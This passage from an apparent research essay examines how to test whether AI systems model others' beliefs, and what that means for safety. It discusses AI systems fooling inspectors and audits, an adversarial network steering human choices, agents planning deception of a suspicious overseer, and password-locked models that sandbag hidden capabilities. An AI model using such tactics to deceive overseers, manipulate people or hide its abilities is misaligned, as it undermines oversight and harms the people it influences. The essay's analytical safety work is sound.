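In the third row, Zhu and colleagues could read the character's belief from these heads with a probe, but pushing the heads along the probe's direction had almost no effect. Only a direction that contrasted the belief with reality had a large effect. Pushing along that direction, which was derived from questions about beliefs, also raised accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what a mistaken character would do next. This result comes closest to the editing test because changing something about the belief also changed the predicted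 action accordingly, though not by much.

The push was meant to improve the model's answers, which isn't quite what the editing test requires. If it had made the model treat Noor as mistaken, the model should also have been wrong about her in most stories where she saw the swap. Accuracy on those stories fell only from 95% to 85%, and part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. The push may have strengthened a distinction the model already drew from the story, rather than replacing one belief with another.

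Other results suggest that these representations are fragile. In a study that van Duijn and colleagues describe, Matteo Bortoletto and others found that language models' representations of the true situation are fairly stable, while their representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that the word "thinks" in a question makes models more likely to attribute a false belief, even when the character knows the truth. When they asked one model about a character who always knew where the item was, its answers still depended on what the other character knew.

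### Alice, a photograph and a line of code

Even when editing a represented belief changes the prediction correctly, the edited representation may not be specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, investigated this in Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In a control version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, so the photograph becomes outdated. A third task used a few lines of Python code in which a variable is either a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the list changes, or another name for the same list, which changes with it.

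Sahin and colleagues found 22 attention heads that seemed to signal whether Alice's belief was out of date. For belief stories, photograph stories and Python programs, they measured how the heads' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date cases, then added each difference while the model answered questions about Alice. The difference from the photograph stories shifted the model's prediction of where Alice would go 111% as much as the difference from the belief stories did, and the difference from the Python programs shifted it 75% as much. When the same changes were shuffled among the heads, the prediction barely moved. The heads apparently signal that a belief, picture or list no longer matches the world.

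The transfer was weaker in other directions. On questions about photographs, the Python difference was only 23% as effective as the photograph difference. Sahin and colleagues also note that they may have missed other mechanisms specific to beliefs. A shared mechanism doesn't mean that the model fails to represent Alice's belief, since it could use one general signal for outdated information and separately track whose information it is. Testing this requires a story with two characters and a photograph. If the model works this way, editing Alice's belief should change its prediction of where Alice will go, but not its predictions about Bob or its answers about what the photograph shows.

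Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a similar division of labor. They gave language models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One small set of internal dimensions, the *slot*, holds the color the model is about to give as its answer. Another, the *router*, selects whether to answer from Anna's belief or from reality. They found the slot by changing answers about Anna's belief, but it also controlled answers about the real cup, 87% to 95% as strongly. When they edited the router for beliefs, the model switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it was.

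A researcher who edited only the slot would therefore conclude that the model doesn't separate belief from reality, although its answers clearly do. Using a probe would mislead her in the opposite direction. In one of the models, a probe perfectly classified whether a color word belonged to the belief or to reality, but the slot that controlled the answers didn't carry that distinction. Steele and colleagues never asked the models what anyone would do, so their results don't show whether the models would use the belief to predict an action.

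### When an edit misleads

An edit can put a network into a state it never enters by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many editing methods. Some experiments multiply an internal feature by up to 15. Such a state may be harmless, or it may activate parts of the network that play no role in normal operation. In the two-box room, a crude edit could produce the right prediction through a pathway the network never uses when predicting real opponents.

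*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a flexible enough method for matching a network's activity to a set of variables can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers using such a method could therefore find a goal and a belief in every network. The paper also reviews a dispute over how often edits succeed through a normally dormant pathway.

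One safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited activity is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, does this with the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here a is the edited activity, μ is its average during normal runs, and Σ describes how its components usually vary together. With a single component, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. The library flags edits with D above 2 and treats them as suspicious if they also have a large effect. The right threshold depends on the number of components, because ordinary activity in 64 independent components typically has a D of about 8.

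Copying activity from a real round is safer still than inventing it. To change the belief from "red on left" to "red on right", a researcher can run the network on a round in which the opponent watched the swap, then copy only the belief variable into the round in which the opponent was facing away. The resulting prediction should match the network's prediction for the round she copied from, because the opponent's goal and the positions of the tokens are the same in both rounds.

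Researchers can also test a variable by removing it while the network runs normally, without adding anything to the network. When Steele and colleagues removed the router for beliefs from one model, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the router, but removal also changes the network's activity, so the test can't rule out every side effect.

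A failed edit is harder to interpret. A network may spread an opponent's belief over thousands of activations, or store it in several places, so that the rest of the network corrects a change to one of them. It may also use different variables from those the researcher expects. Nanda and colleagues later found simple linear codes for the pieces in the Othello network only when they described each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A network might likewise encode "sees what I see" instead of "thinks red is on the left", and an edit aimed at the token's location would miss it. Before concluding that a network has no belief variable, a researcher should show that her method finds one in a network of similar size that was trained to have it.

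Most of these experiments edit a network that is answering a question or watching someone else. According to van Duijn and colleagues, nobody had yet edited a language model's representation of another player's beliefs during a game such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. That experiment would show whether the model uses this representation to choose its own moves when no one has asked what the other player thinks.

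## Which criteria matter for which safety concern?

Some dangers arise only if a system represents what people believe, but others require much less. A developer therefore can't tell whether a system is dangerous just by finding a belief variable inside its network.

The best-known case for building AI without human models (parts that capture how people think, judge or behave) comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they asked safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without them. They don't ask how much theory of mind each of their concerns requires, and the answers differ widely:

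| Concern | Weakest capacity that could raise it | Does it take belief attribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits become less independent | Predicting what people will approve of | No |
| A bug distorts the system's objective | An objective built from people's preferences or approval | No |
| Someone threatens what the system values | An objective that depends on what happens to people | No |
| The system steers people by habit or prediction | Behavior rules, or actions that earned reward before | No |
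| The system plans to mislead people about facts | Tracking what a person has seen or heard | Yes, at least in a limited form |
| The system plans to hide its aims or outwit a suspicious overseer | Representing what the overseer believes about the system | Yes, and usually nested |
| The system mistreats simulated minds | Unknown, because it depends on how the system computes its predictions | Not necessarily |
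| Unexpected agents arise inside the system | Imitating people, or searching for plans that a person might make | No |

### Audits, bugs and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Before using it, people run it on invented city data and inspect the designs. If the system knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good only because the system selected it for looking good. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

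Suppose 80% of a system's designs are good, and every good design looks good to the inspectors. If one in ten bad designs also looks good by chance, a design that passes inspection is good with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.98. But if the system makes all its bad designs look good, that probability is only 0.8, the same as without inspection.

The system can do this with a network that predicts from past ratings whether inspectors will approve each design. Such a network models the inspectors' behavior and needn't represent what they believe about transit. Removing the network doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who keep rejecting and repairing a system until its designs pass may end up with one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system.

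A model of approval also makes some bugs worse. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an error that reverses the sign of the system's objective, which seems more dangerous if the objective is satisfying people than if it is solving puzzles. OpenAI had such a bug while training a language model on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers noticed only after training had finished because they were asleep while it ran.

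A system needs even less understanding of others to be vulnerable to threats. If it cares about people's welfare, someone who understands the system can pressure it by threatening to harm them, even if the system can't model anyone's mind. To plan a threat of its own, the system would need goal attribution, because a threat works only if it targets something the victim wants to protect.

### Steering people with a behavior rule

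Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a good psychological model would make it much easier for a system to manipulate people, but a model of behavior may be enough for manipulation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied a simple game in which people repeatedly choose the left or right square and sometimes earn a reward. They trained a recurrent network to predict the choices of 484 people from records of their play. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this network toward one of the squares. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just give one square more rewards.

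When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose its target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. The adversary tended to put rewards on the target when a person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. The predictive network might have tracked something like a person's expectation of reward, but its training only required it to predict choices. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) modeled people's behavior under this kind of manipulation with networks of just four internal units. People's earlier behavior also partly predicted who would be susceptible.

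A system rewarded for influencing people may not even need to predict them, since it can learn the influence as a habit in Ho and colleagues' sense. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Cicero, an AI player of the negotiation game Diplomacy, which learned to withhold information without an explicit model of its opponents.

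### Planned deception

Habits are less useful in situations that are new to the system. To mislead another agent there, the system has to work out what that agent will conclude. To hide a token, it can just track where the other agent last saw the token, but lying about a token that doesn't exist requires something closer to attributing a belief to that agent.

To hide its own aims, an agent has to model more of its opponent's mind, because the belief it wants to create is about the agent's own mental state. Alon and colleagues simulated this with a buyer and a seller who meet only once. The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange, which are at different distances, and eats it. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second round. If a naive buyer walks eight steps for an apple when the orange is two steps away, the seller concludes that the apple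 is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8.

A more sophisticated buyer simulates the seller's inference before choosing. When the apple is very close, it takes the apple even if it prefers oranges, because the seller will then make the orange cheaper. The buyer deceives the seller because it maximizes its reward using a model of what the seller would infer about its preferences, even though nobody programmed it to deceive.

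A suspicious seller expects this trick, so it ignores the choice of a nearby apple and prices both fruits the same. Alon and colleagues then added another level of nesting by giving the buyer a model of this suspicious seller, but the buyer could manage only minor tricks. In this simple game, the seller's suspicion limited deception more than the buyer's extra reasoning helped it. However, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) describes simulated agents so suspicious that they mistook honest partners for tricksters and did worse as a result.

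### Simulated minds and unexpected agents

A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a model "mind crime", and Kumar and Garrabrant think systems that model people are more likely to commit it.

None of the behavioral tests measures this risk. In the two-box room, one observer could arrive at 0.74 by counting past rounds, another by reasoning about a goal and a belief, and a third by simulating the opponent's whole brain many times. All three would give the same answer in every test, but only the third raises an obvious moral question. Looking for a belief variable inside a network doesn't measure the risk either. The level-2 program in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek games stores nested beliefs in 37 numbers, and few people would worry about the welfare of its modeled opponents. Conversely, a brain simulation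 might contain no separate variable for anyone's beliefs.

Kumar and Garrabrant's last concern is that a system built to predict people might create agents inside itself. People plan, so the system might predict them by searching through possible planners, and it could end up running one that has goals of its own. They think human models add only a little to this risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct route, in which a language model picks up human drives such as self-preservation by learning to imitate human writing. A test of goal attribution could miss both problems because it checks what the system represents about others, not whether the system has goals itself.

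### Strict criteria reassure less

Only two of the eight rows clearly require belief attribution. If a developer says that a system has no theory of mind because it fails false-belief tests, that may be relevant to planned deception, but it has almost no bearing on audits, bugs or learned manipulation. Dezfouli and colleagues never trained their adversary to represent a belief, yet it still steered people.

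When a developer says that a system has no model of minds, the claim rules out less if the criterion is strict, because more systems fail a strict criterion. Under Butterfill and Apperly's demanding definition, a system could track what every overseer has seen and predict what each will approve of, and still have no theory of mind. To reassure people about a particular harm, the developer would have to say that the system lacks even the weakest capacity that could cause it.

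Skeptics in animal research, such as Povinelli and Vonk, want to avoid overestimating what chimpanzees understand about other minds. A safety engineer has more reason to worry about underestimating a system. Even if a behavior rule explains the system's success, that rule could still cause harm.

A very broad criterion also covers harmless systems. A program that forecasts how many passengers will use a station has a human model in the broad sense. Treating it like a system that predicts which arguments will persuade its inspectors would waste effort, so the criterion should depend on the safety concern.

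### From game opponents to people

An agent that represents its opponents' goals in a card game may know nothing about people, but it may have learned a general way of combining goals and beliefs, which it could apply to people once it had information about them. Garrabrant discussed this with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). An audience member suggested that a system that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant called thinking about agents in general "already scary, but not as scary" as modeling people.

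How much an agent learns about people depends on whom it trains with. An agent that plays only against copies of itself learns about its own way of playing, and its only information about people comes from the game's design. Zhang and colleagues couldn't detect a representation of partners' skill in agents trained this way on a cooking game. Even if such an agent passed a false-belief test, it might know nothing about what people notice or find convincing.

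Small differences in training can affect whether a system has a human model. Keep The Future Human, a proposal for limiting AI to controllable tools, gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a capable but narrow system. The original AlphaGo learned to predict moves from records of human games before it played against itself, so it had a human model in the broad sense. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself.

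Simulated populations are an intermediate case. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary using 1,000 simulated players that learned the value of each square from their rewards, and without any records of people, it got such players to choose the target 73.4% of the time. But psychologists use the same learning rule to describe human choices, so designers can give the adversary a model of people by making the simulated players realistic. Whether its methods would then work on people depends on how realistic those players are. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained on human records predicted choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma significantly better than earlier methods, and suggests that models based on reward miss some features of human decisions.

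Records of human behavior give a system the most direct information about people, even in a narrow domain. Dezfouli and colleagues' records, which showed only how people chose between two squares, were enough to influence people in that game, though they would be useless for writing propaganda. Restricting a system to one domain therefore does little to prevent manipulation within that domain if the system has records of how people behave there.

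### Can a useful system know nothing about people?

Shah objects that useful systems need a great deal of information about what people want, even if nobody explicitly builds a model of people. He imagines all the behaviors an AI system could have and asks how much information it takes to pick out the right one. Each bit halves the possibilities, so twenty bits leave about one in a million. A general instruction such as "avoid large side effects" supplies relatively few bits. Shah thinks that a system with enough bits to be very useful already understands people well enough to model them, and that avoiding human models therefore limits performance.

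Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this. A transit network is for people, so its designer can hardly avoid modeling passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. They also accept that explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could fill these gaps without a model of humans.

In the 2021 conversation, Shah proposed rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people. He argued that a system's rating depends mainly on its task, and he favored directing AI toward physics and engineering over sales and marketing. He accepted Garrabrant's point that human feedback on how a system reasons, not just on its results, gives it more information about people. This added information matters most in a subject like physics, where the system would otherwise learn little about people.

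By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he was much more pessimistic about telling whether a system that was supposed to think about people was helping or manipulating them. Inspection is easier if any thought about people counts as a warning.

This argument depends on a broad criterion. If the inspector looked only for represented beliefs, a system could use behavior rules to influence people without triggering the warning. Shah's objection is also strongest against a broad criterion, because almost any useful system has some information about people. A broad criterion would therefore make the absence of modeling most reassuring, but also hardest for a useful system to achieve.

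Shah agreed that a moderately superhuman system for science might be safer if it knew little about people, since it would struggle to deceive them. He worried more about far more capable versions, which could seek resources, investigate the world and learn about people quickly. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such systems forever. He thought their risks differed from those of systems that learn under human oversight, because a system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in alien ways. He thought both approaches deserved study. Shah guessed the overseen approach was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

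### Proposals that leave something out

Recent proposals differ on what a system should lack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence, and gives protein folding as its example of intelligence in a narrow domain. A system that predicts protein shapes has little use for a model of humans, but that is because of its subject matter.

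A specialized model trained on physics simulations to analyze buildings might learn little about people, but a legal model would have to learn a lot. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends specialized language models for parts of engineering, medicine, law and finance because they should be less likely to give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also defends specialization as useful. Both papers weaken the claim that a system must be general to be useful, but neither argues for specialization on the grounds that it avoids models of people.

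Developers can also remove a subject from a general model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the main training documents contained at most two terms from a list of suspicious words, so the filter could keep them without further checks. Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out, because people wrote most of the documents.

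*We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world not ours*, an online essay, relies most directly on a model's lack of knowledge about humans. It proposes using current models to invent a world unlike ours, then training new models only on that world. The author expects a capable model to come up with deception by itself, but thinks it would find subtle manipulation difficult without an accurate picture of people. The new model might therefore understand agents in general while lacking information about humans. The author admits that traces of human writing could let the model reconstruct the real world, which would be disastrous for the plan. The model would also need some facts about our world to do useful work in it.

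Bengio and colleagues take the opposite approach with Scientist AI, a system that predicts people's plans and deceptions but isn't supposed to have goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the system tries to explain an expressed desire without adopting it. Its training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people read it. The safety case therefore depends on the system lacking agency, and passing a false-belief test wouldn't weaken that case.

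Alon and colleagues' results offer some support for this approach. They stress that theory of mind alone didn't make their buyer deceptive, since it also stood to gain at the seller's expense. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop someone from misusing the predictor or building it into an agent. Such an agent could use everything the predictor has learned about people. Removing the predictor's goals also doesn't address the concern about simulated minds, because the predictor might still simulate people in detail to predict what they will do.

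## What evidence could show that a system has no model of minds?

No single experiment can show that a network does not represent an opponent's beliefs. If a test finds no such representation, the test may be too weak, the task may be unsuitable, or the network may have a capacity that it did not need for the task. One good experiment can be enough to show that the representation exists, for example if editing the represented belief changes the predicted action in the way the new belief implies.

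A test can easily miss a belief representation. Editing the built-in belief channel in Doering and colleagues' pedestrian network barely changed its predictions, so a researcher who didn't know about the channel might well have concluded that the network represented no beliefs.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty in language models. It says that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't give it a French–English dictionary. It is hard to show that a model doesn't possess a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might elicit it.

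### Planting a belief code

One remedy is to run the test on positive and negative controls. Researchers can train some networks to represent where the opponent thinks the token is, and train others in rooms that never contain an opponent. A colleague who doesn't know which networks are which then tests them all. The test's *detection rate* is the share of the first group in which she finds the representation. Its *specificity* is the share of the second group in which she finds none.

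The planted code should be at least as hard to find as one that training might produce by itself. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about language models that researchers train to withhold what they know. If almost any method can extract the knowledge, a method's success shows only that the control was weak. Researchers also have to check that later training hasn't destroyed the planted ability before they search for it.

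The way researchers train a control also affects how often a test detects it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined the logit lens, which translates a language model's intermediate activations into words. Retraining one control raised the accuracy of recovering its hidden rule with the logit lens from 56% to 76%. The retraining also made the control more capable and its output more natural, which might be expected to make the rule harder to find. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of control that produced it. Researchers should plant codes in several ways, such as early or late in training and in one layer or spread over many, and rely on the lowest rate they find.

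### Probes that miss

Most of the probes in this field are linear. Suppose a network separately represents where the token is and whether the opponent's information is up to date. With two boxes, these two facts determine what the opponent believes:

| | Opponent is up to date | Opponent is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| **Token on the left** | Thinks left | Thinks right |
| **Token on the right** | Thinks right | Thinks left |

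As in the test for goals, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, and it will typically do no better than chance if it trains on equal numbers of each. A small nonlinear probe can classify all four correctly. A network could plausibly work this way, since Sahin and colleagues found attention heads in a language model that seem to signal outdated information of any kind.

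Researchers should therefore use both linear and nonlinear probes. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, they should follow up with an intervention, because the probe may have combined the two facts itself.

A probe can also miss a representation because it is applied at the wrong time. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, trained agents to walk down a corridor to a fork and then go up or down to reach a goal. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls were swapped, and most of the agents had to discover this. When agents first reached the fork, a linear probe could identify whether the controls were swapped only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When they returned to the fork after trying one branch, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with a memory and 50% for an agent without one. A researcher who had probed only the first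 visit would have concluded that none of the agents represented the controls.

Even a well-timed probe detects only what is active while the network runs. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) discusses language models trained to forget dangerous facts. After one such treatment, probes could no longer detect the facts accurately, but people could still draw them out with clever prompts. The facts were still in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

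### Brief fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further, can bring out abilities that probes and ordinary tests miss. To measure how well it works, Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

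On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Recovering one ability could also unlock others, even those locked with different passwords. Fine-tuning was less effective when the demonstrations were often wrong or when the model couldn't imitate them well.

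A later study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), had less success with two password-locked versions of the language model Mistral. Fine-tuning all their weights brought accuracy to only 28% and 18%, and a lighter form of fine-tuning brought it to 39% and 21%, with large differences between runs. Five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, brought it to 58% and 51%. Researchers therefore need to try several methods before they conclude that an ability is missing.

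Researchers could fine-tune a network on a few hundred rounds with opponents who hold false beliefs and measure how quickly its predictions improve. Fast improvement would suggest that the network already had most of the capacity it needed. But Deeb and Roger point out that the speed of relearning means little without a baseline, because nobody knows in advance how fast it must be to show that the capacity was already there.

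To test whether a model has forgotten a set of facts, researchers split the facts into two groups so that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess the other, as with the dates of unrelated events. They retrain the model on the first group and test it on the second. If the model gets the second group right, it must have kept those facts all along. For facts learned in the models' original training, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tested.

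Abilities are harder to divide up this way, because a network that practices on moved tokens might learn something that helps it with false labels, even if it had no such ability before. The test therefore needs a comparison network of the same size that has never been trained against a mistaken opponent. If the system learns to predict opponents misled by false labels after 200 rounds and the comparison network needs 20,000, the system probably had most of the capacity already. If both need 200, the task is easy to learn, and a system that keeps learning while people use it could soon acquire the capacity.

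### When the opponent's mistakes matter

A network may also fail a test because tracking what its opponent has seen doesn't help it do the task. Mon-Williams and colleagues' cooking agents, for example, kept much less information about partners they couldn't direct.

Suppose an agent in the two-box room scores a point by guarding the box that the opponent opens first. If someone has moved the token while the opponent was facing away, guarding the old box works 74% of the time and guarding the new one works 26%. In all other rounds, tracking what the opponent has seen makes no difference. If these unseen moves happen in half of all rounds, tracking adds 0.24 points per round. If they happen in 2% of rounds, it adds less than 0.01, and training may never produce it.

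Some games also have a solution that requires no model of the opponent, such as choosing at random in hide-and-seek. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether theory of mind is necessary only when an agent can't find such a solution, or whether complicated situations can make it worthwhile even when one exists. Before testing a network on a game, researchers can check that a hand-built observer with a belief term scores clearly higher than the best behavior rule they can write. If it doesn't, a failure to use beliefs in that game is very weak evidence that the network has no model of minds.

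### What a negative result is worth

The detection rate determines how much a negative result should reassure anyone. If d is the detection rate and s the specificity, Bayes' rule gives

P(present | negative) = P(present) × (1 − d) / [P(present) × (1 − d) + P(absent) × s]

Suppose, for illustration, that a belief code is as likely to be present as absent before the test, and that the test's specificity is 95%. If the test detects 90% of planted codes, the probability that the network has one after a negative result is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. If it detects only half, the probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475), or about 34%. The table also gives results for a network that was unlikely to have such a code before the test.

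| Detection rate | Chance of a code after a negative result, if it was 50% before | If it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 10% | About 1% |
| 50% | About 34% | About 6% |

The detection rate is an estimate. If researchers find 18 of 20 planted codes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the odds of a code were even before the test, a negative result would still leave about a 25% chance of one at the lower end of that interval. A second test helps only if it finds codes that the first one misses. Two negative results from independent tests with 90% detection rates would reduce the chance to about 1%, but two linear probes are likely to miss the same codes.

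Researchers can also count how often a system exploits an opponent's false belief. Suppose it has 300 independent chances and never does. If its true rate were p, the probability of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If their scoring detects only half the cases, the bound rises to about 2%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are ten rounds against each of 30 opponents, and the system treats each opponent the same way every time, they count as only 30 trials and the bound is nearly 10%. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the sample, not to kinds of opponent the sample left out. Even in situations like those sampled, a system with a rate just under 1% could exploit false beliefs almost 10,000 times in a million rounds.

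### What competence implies

Several mathematical results show that an agent that performs well enough in enough situations must contain certain information, so a developer who claims it lacks that information is wrong.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose decision doesn't affect its environment, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. They assume that the agent's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy, stays low after any of a very large set of changes to the environment, including changes to variables it can't observe. They also assume that the agent knows which change has happened. They prove that in almost all such environments, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

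An observer that only forecasts which box the opponent will open could meet these conditions. Its score depends on the opponent's action, which depends on the opponent's goal and belief. If its forecasts stay nearly optimal under every change to that belief, then its policies contain information about how the belief leads to action. This comes close to belief attribution, but the theorem assumes far more skill than we can expect from an agent trained on one game. It also doesn't establish how the agent stores the information. An enormous table listing the best forecast for every possible change would satisfy the theorem without having a separate variable for the belief. Even a variable that researchers call a belief might only be a registration.

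Agents that act on their environment need a different theorem, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, provide. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the probability that an action in a given situation has a given result, anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

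|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent can move the token behind the opponent's back every round, and the opponent then goes left with probability 0.74. Researchers tell the agent that its first action must commit it to one goal, either that the opponent goes left at most k times in 50 rounds or that it goes left more than k times. A good agent commits to "more than k" when k is low and to "at most k" when k is high, switching near k = 37, which is 74% of 50. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within 0.07 of the true probability.

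The theorem assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. An opponent can be part of such an environment only if it doesn't learn and the agent can see everything that affects the opponent's choices, including its memory. Under these conditions, the agent's policy must contain the figure 0.74, but a log of past rounds also contains that figure without representing any belief. A developer therefore couldn't claim that such an agent has no model of its opponent's behavior, but could still claim that it attributes no beliefs to the opponent.

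Richens and colleagues stress that their proof shows only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one. An agent's failure to meet the theorem's conditions doesn't show that it has no model, because it might have an accurate one and plan badly.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random. However, the goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't see. If an agent's goals concern only what it observes, it doesn't need to know the hidden state. An opponent's belief is hidden, but most games reward results that everyone can see, such as which box the opponent opens.

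### Training data and task structure

These theorems also suggest a way to argue that a system has no model of minds, by showing that its training gave it no chance or no reason to learn one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. If every opponent in training saw everything, their beliefs always matched the world, and the data couldn't show whether their actions were guided by their beliefs or by the world itself.

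A task may also give the agent no reason to make a distinction. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that agents with low average regret must remember differences that matter to their bets. Consider pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each at least γ more likely to win than a coin flip. If the agent's memory fails to separate the two histories in a share q of test cases, then its average regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is at least

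q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

In the two-box room, an opponent that certainly missed the move goes left with probability 0.9, and one that certainly saw it goes left with probability 0.1, so γ is 0.4. An agent that can't remember whether the opponent saw the move wins half its bets on average, when it could have won 90%. This shortfall of 44% matches the formula for q = 1. If only one test case in a hundred depends on whether the opponent saw the move, the shortfall is 0.4%, and the agent could do very well without remembering it. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals."

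Nayebi calls such memory "belief-like" because it holds the agent's own estimate of a world it can't fully see. The memory needn't represent anyone else's beliefs. The agent in this example could tell the two histories apart by remembering which way the opponent was facing.

Yamin and colleagues prove a related result about hidden conditions like the swapped controls. A nearly optimal agent must distinguish two such conditions in memory if they call for different actions in the same visible situation, but not if one action works well in both. An opponent's belief can be such a condition. A developer could therefore check whether a system's tasks include situations in which two opponents who differ only in their beliefs call for different actions. Predicting protein shapes, for example, involves no such situations.

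An agent may still represent something it doesn't need. ToMnet passed its false-belief test without seeing a swap in training, and probes could partly read partners' speeds even from cooking agents trained with only one partner. The argument from training also fails for any system that starts from a language model, since human writing often describes people who are mistaken. Evidence about training therefore can't replace tests, but it can change the probability we assign to a belief code before testing. If it justifies lowering that probability from 50% to 10%, a negative result from the test with a 90% detection rate lowers it further to about 1%, compared with about 10% if we had started at 50%.

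### Wording the claim

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about what a model can do is about a "testing configuration" unless it specifies how the testers tried to bring the ability out. The same applies to statements about what a model can't do, such as "the system has no model of minds," which doesn't specify what the developer looked for, where they looked, or how well the tests work.

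A defensible claim names its criterion, which should be the weakest capacity that could cause the harm in question. It also names the domain, the tests and their detection rate, and the conditions under which it lapses, because retraining or a new use can make old results irrelevant. A developer of software that controls a warehouse robot might write the following (the figures are invented):

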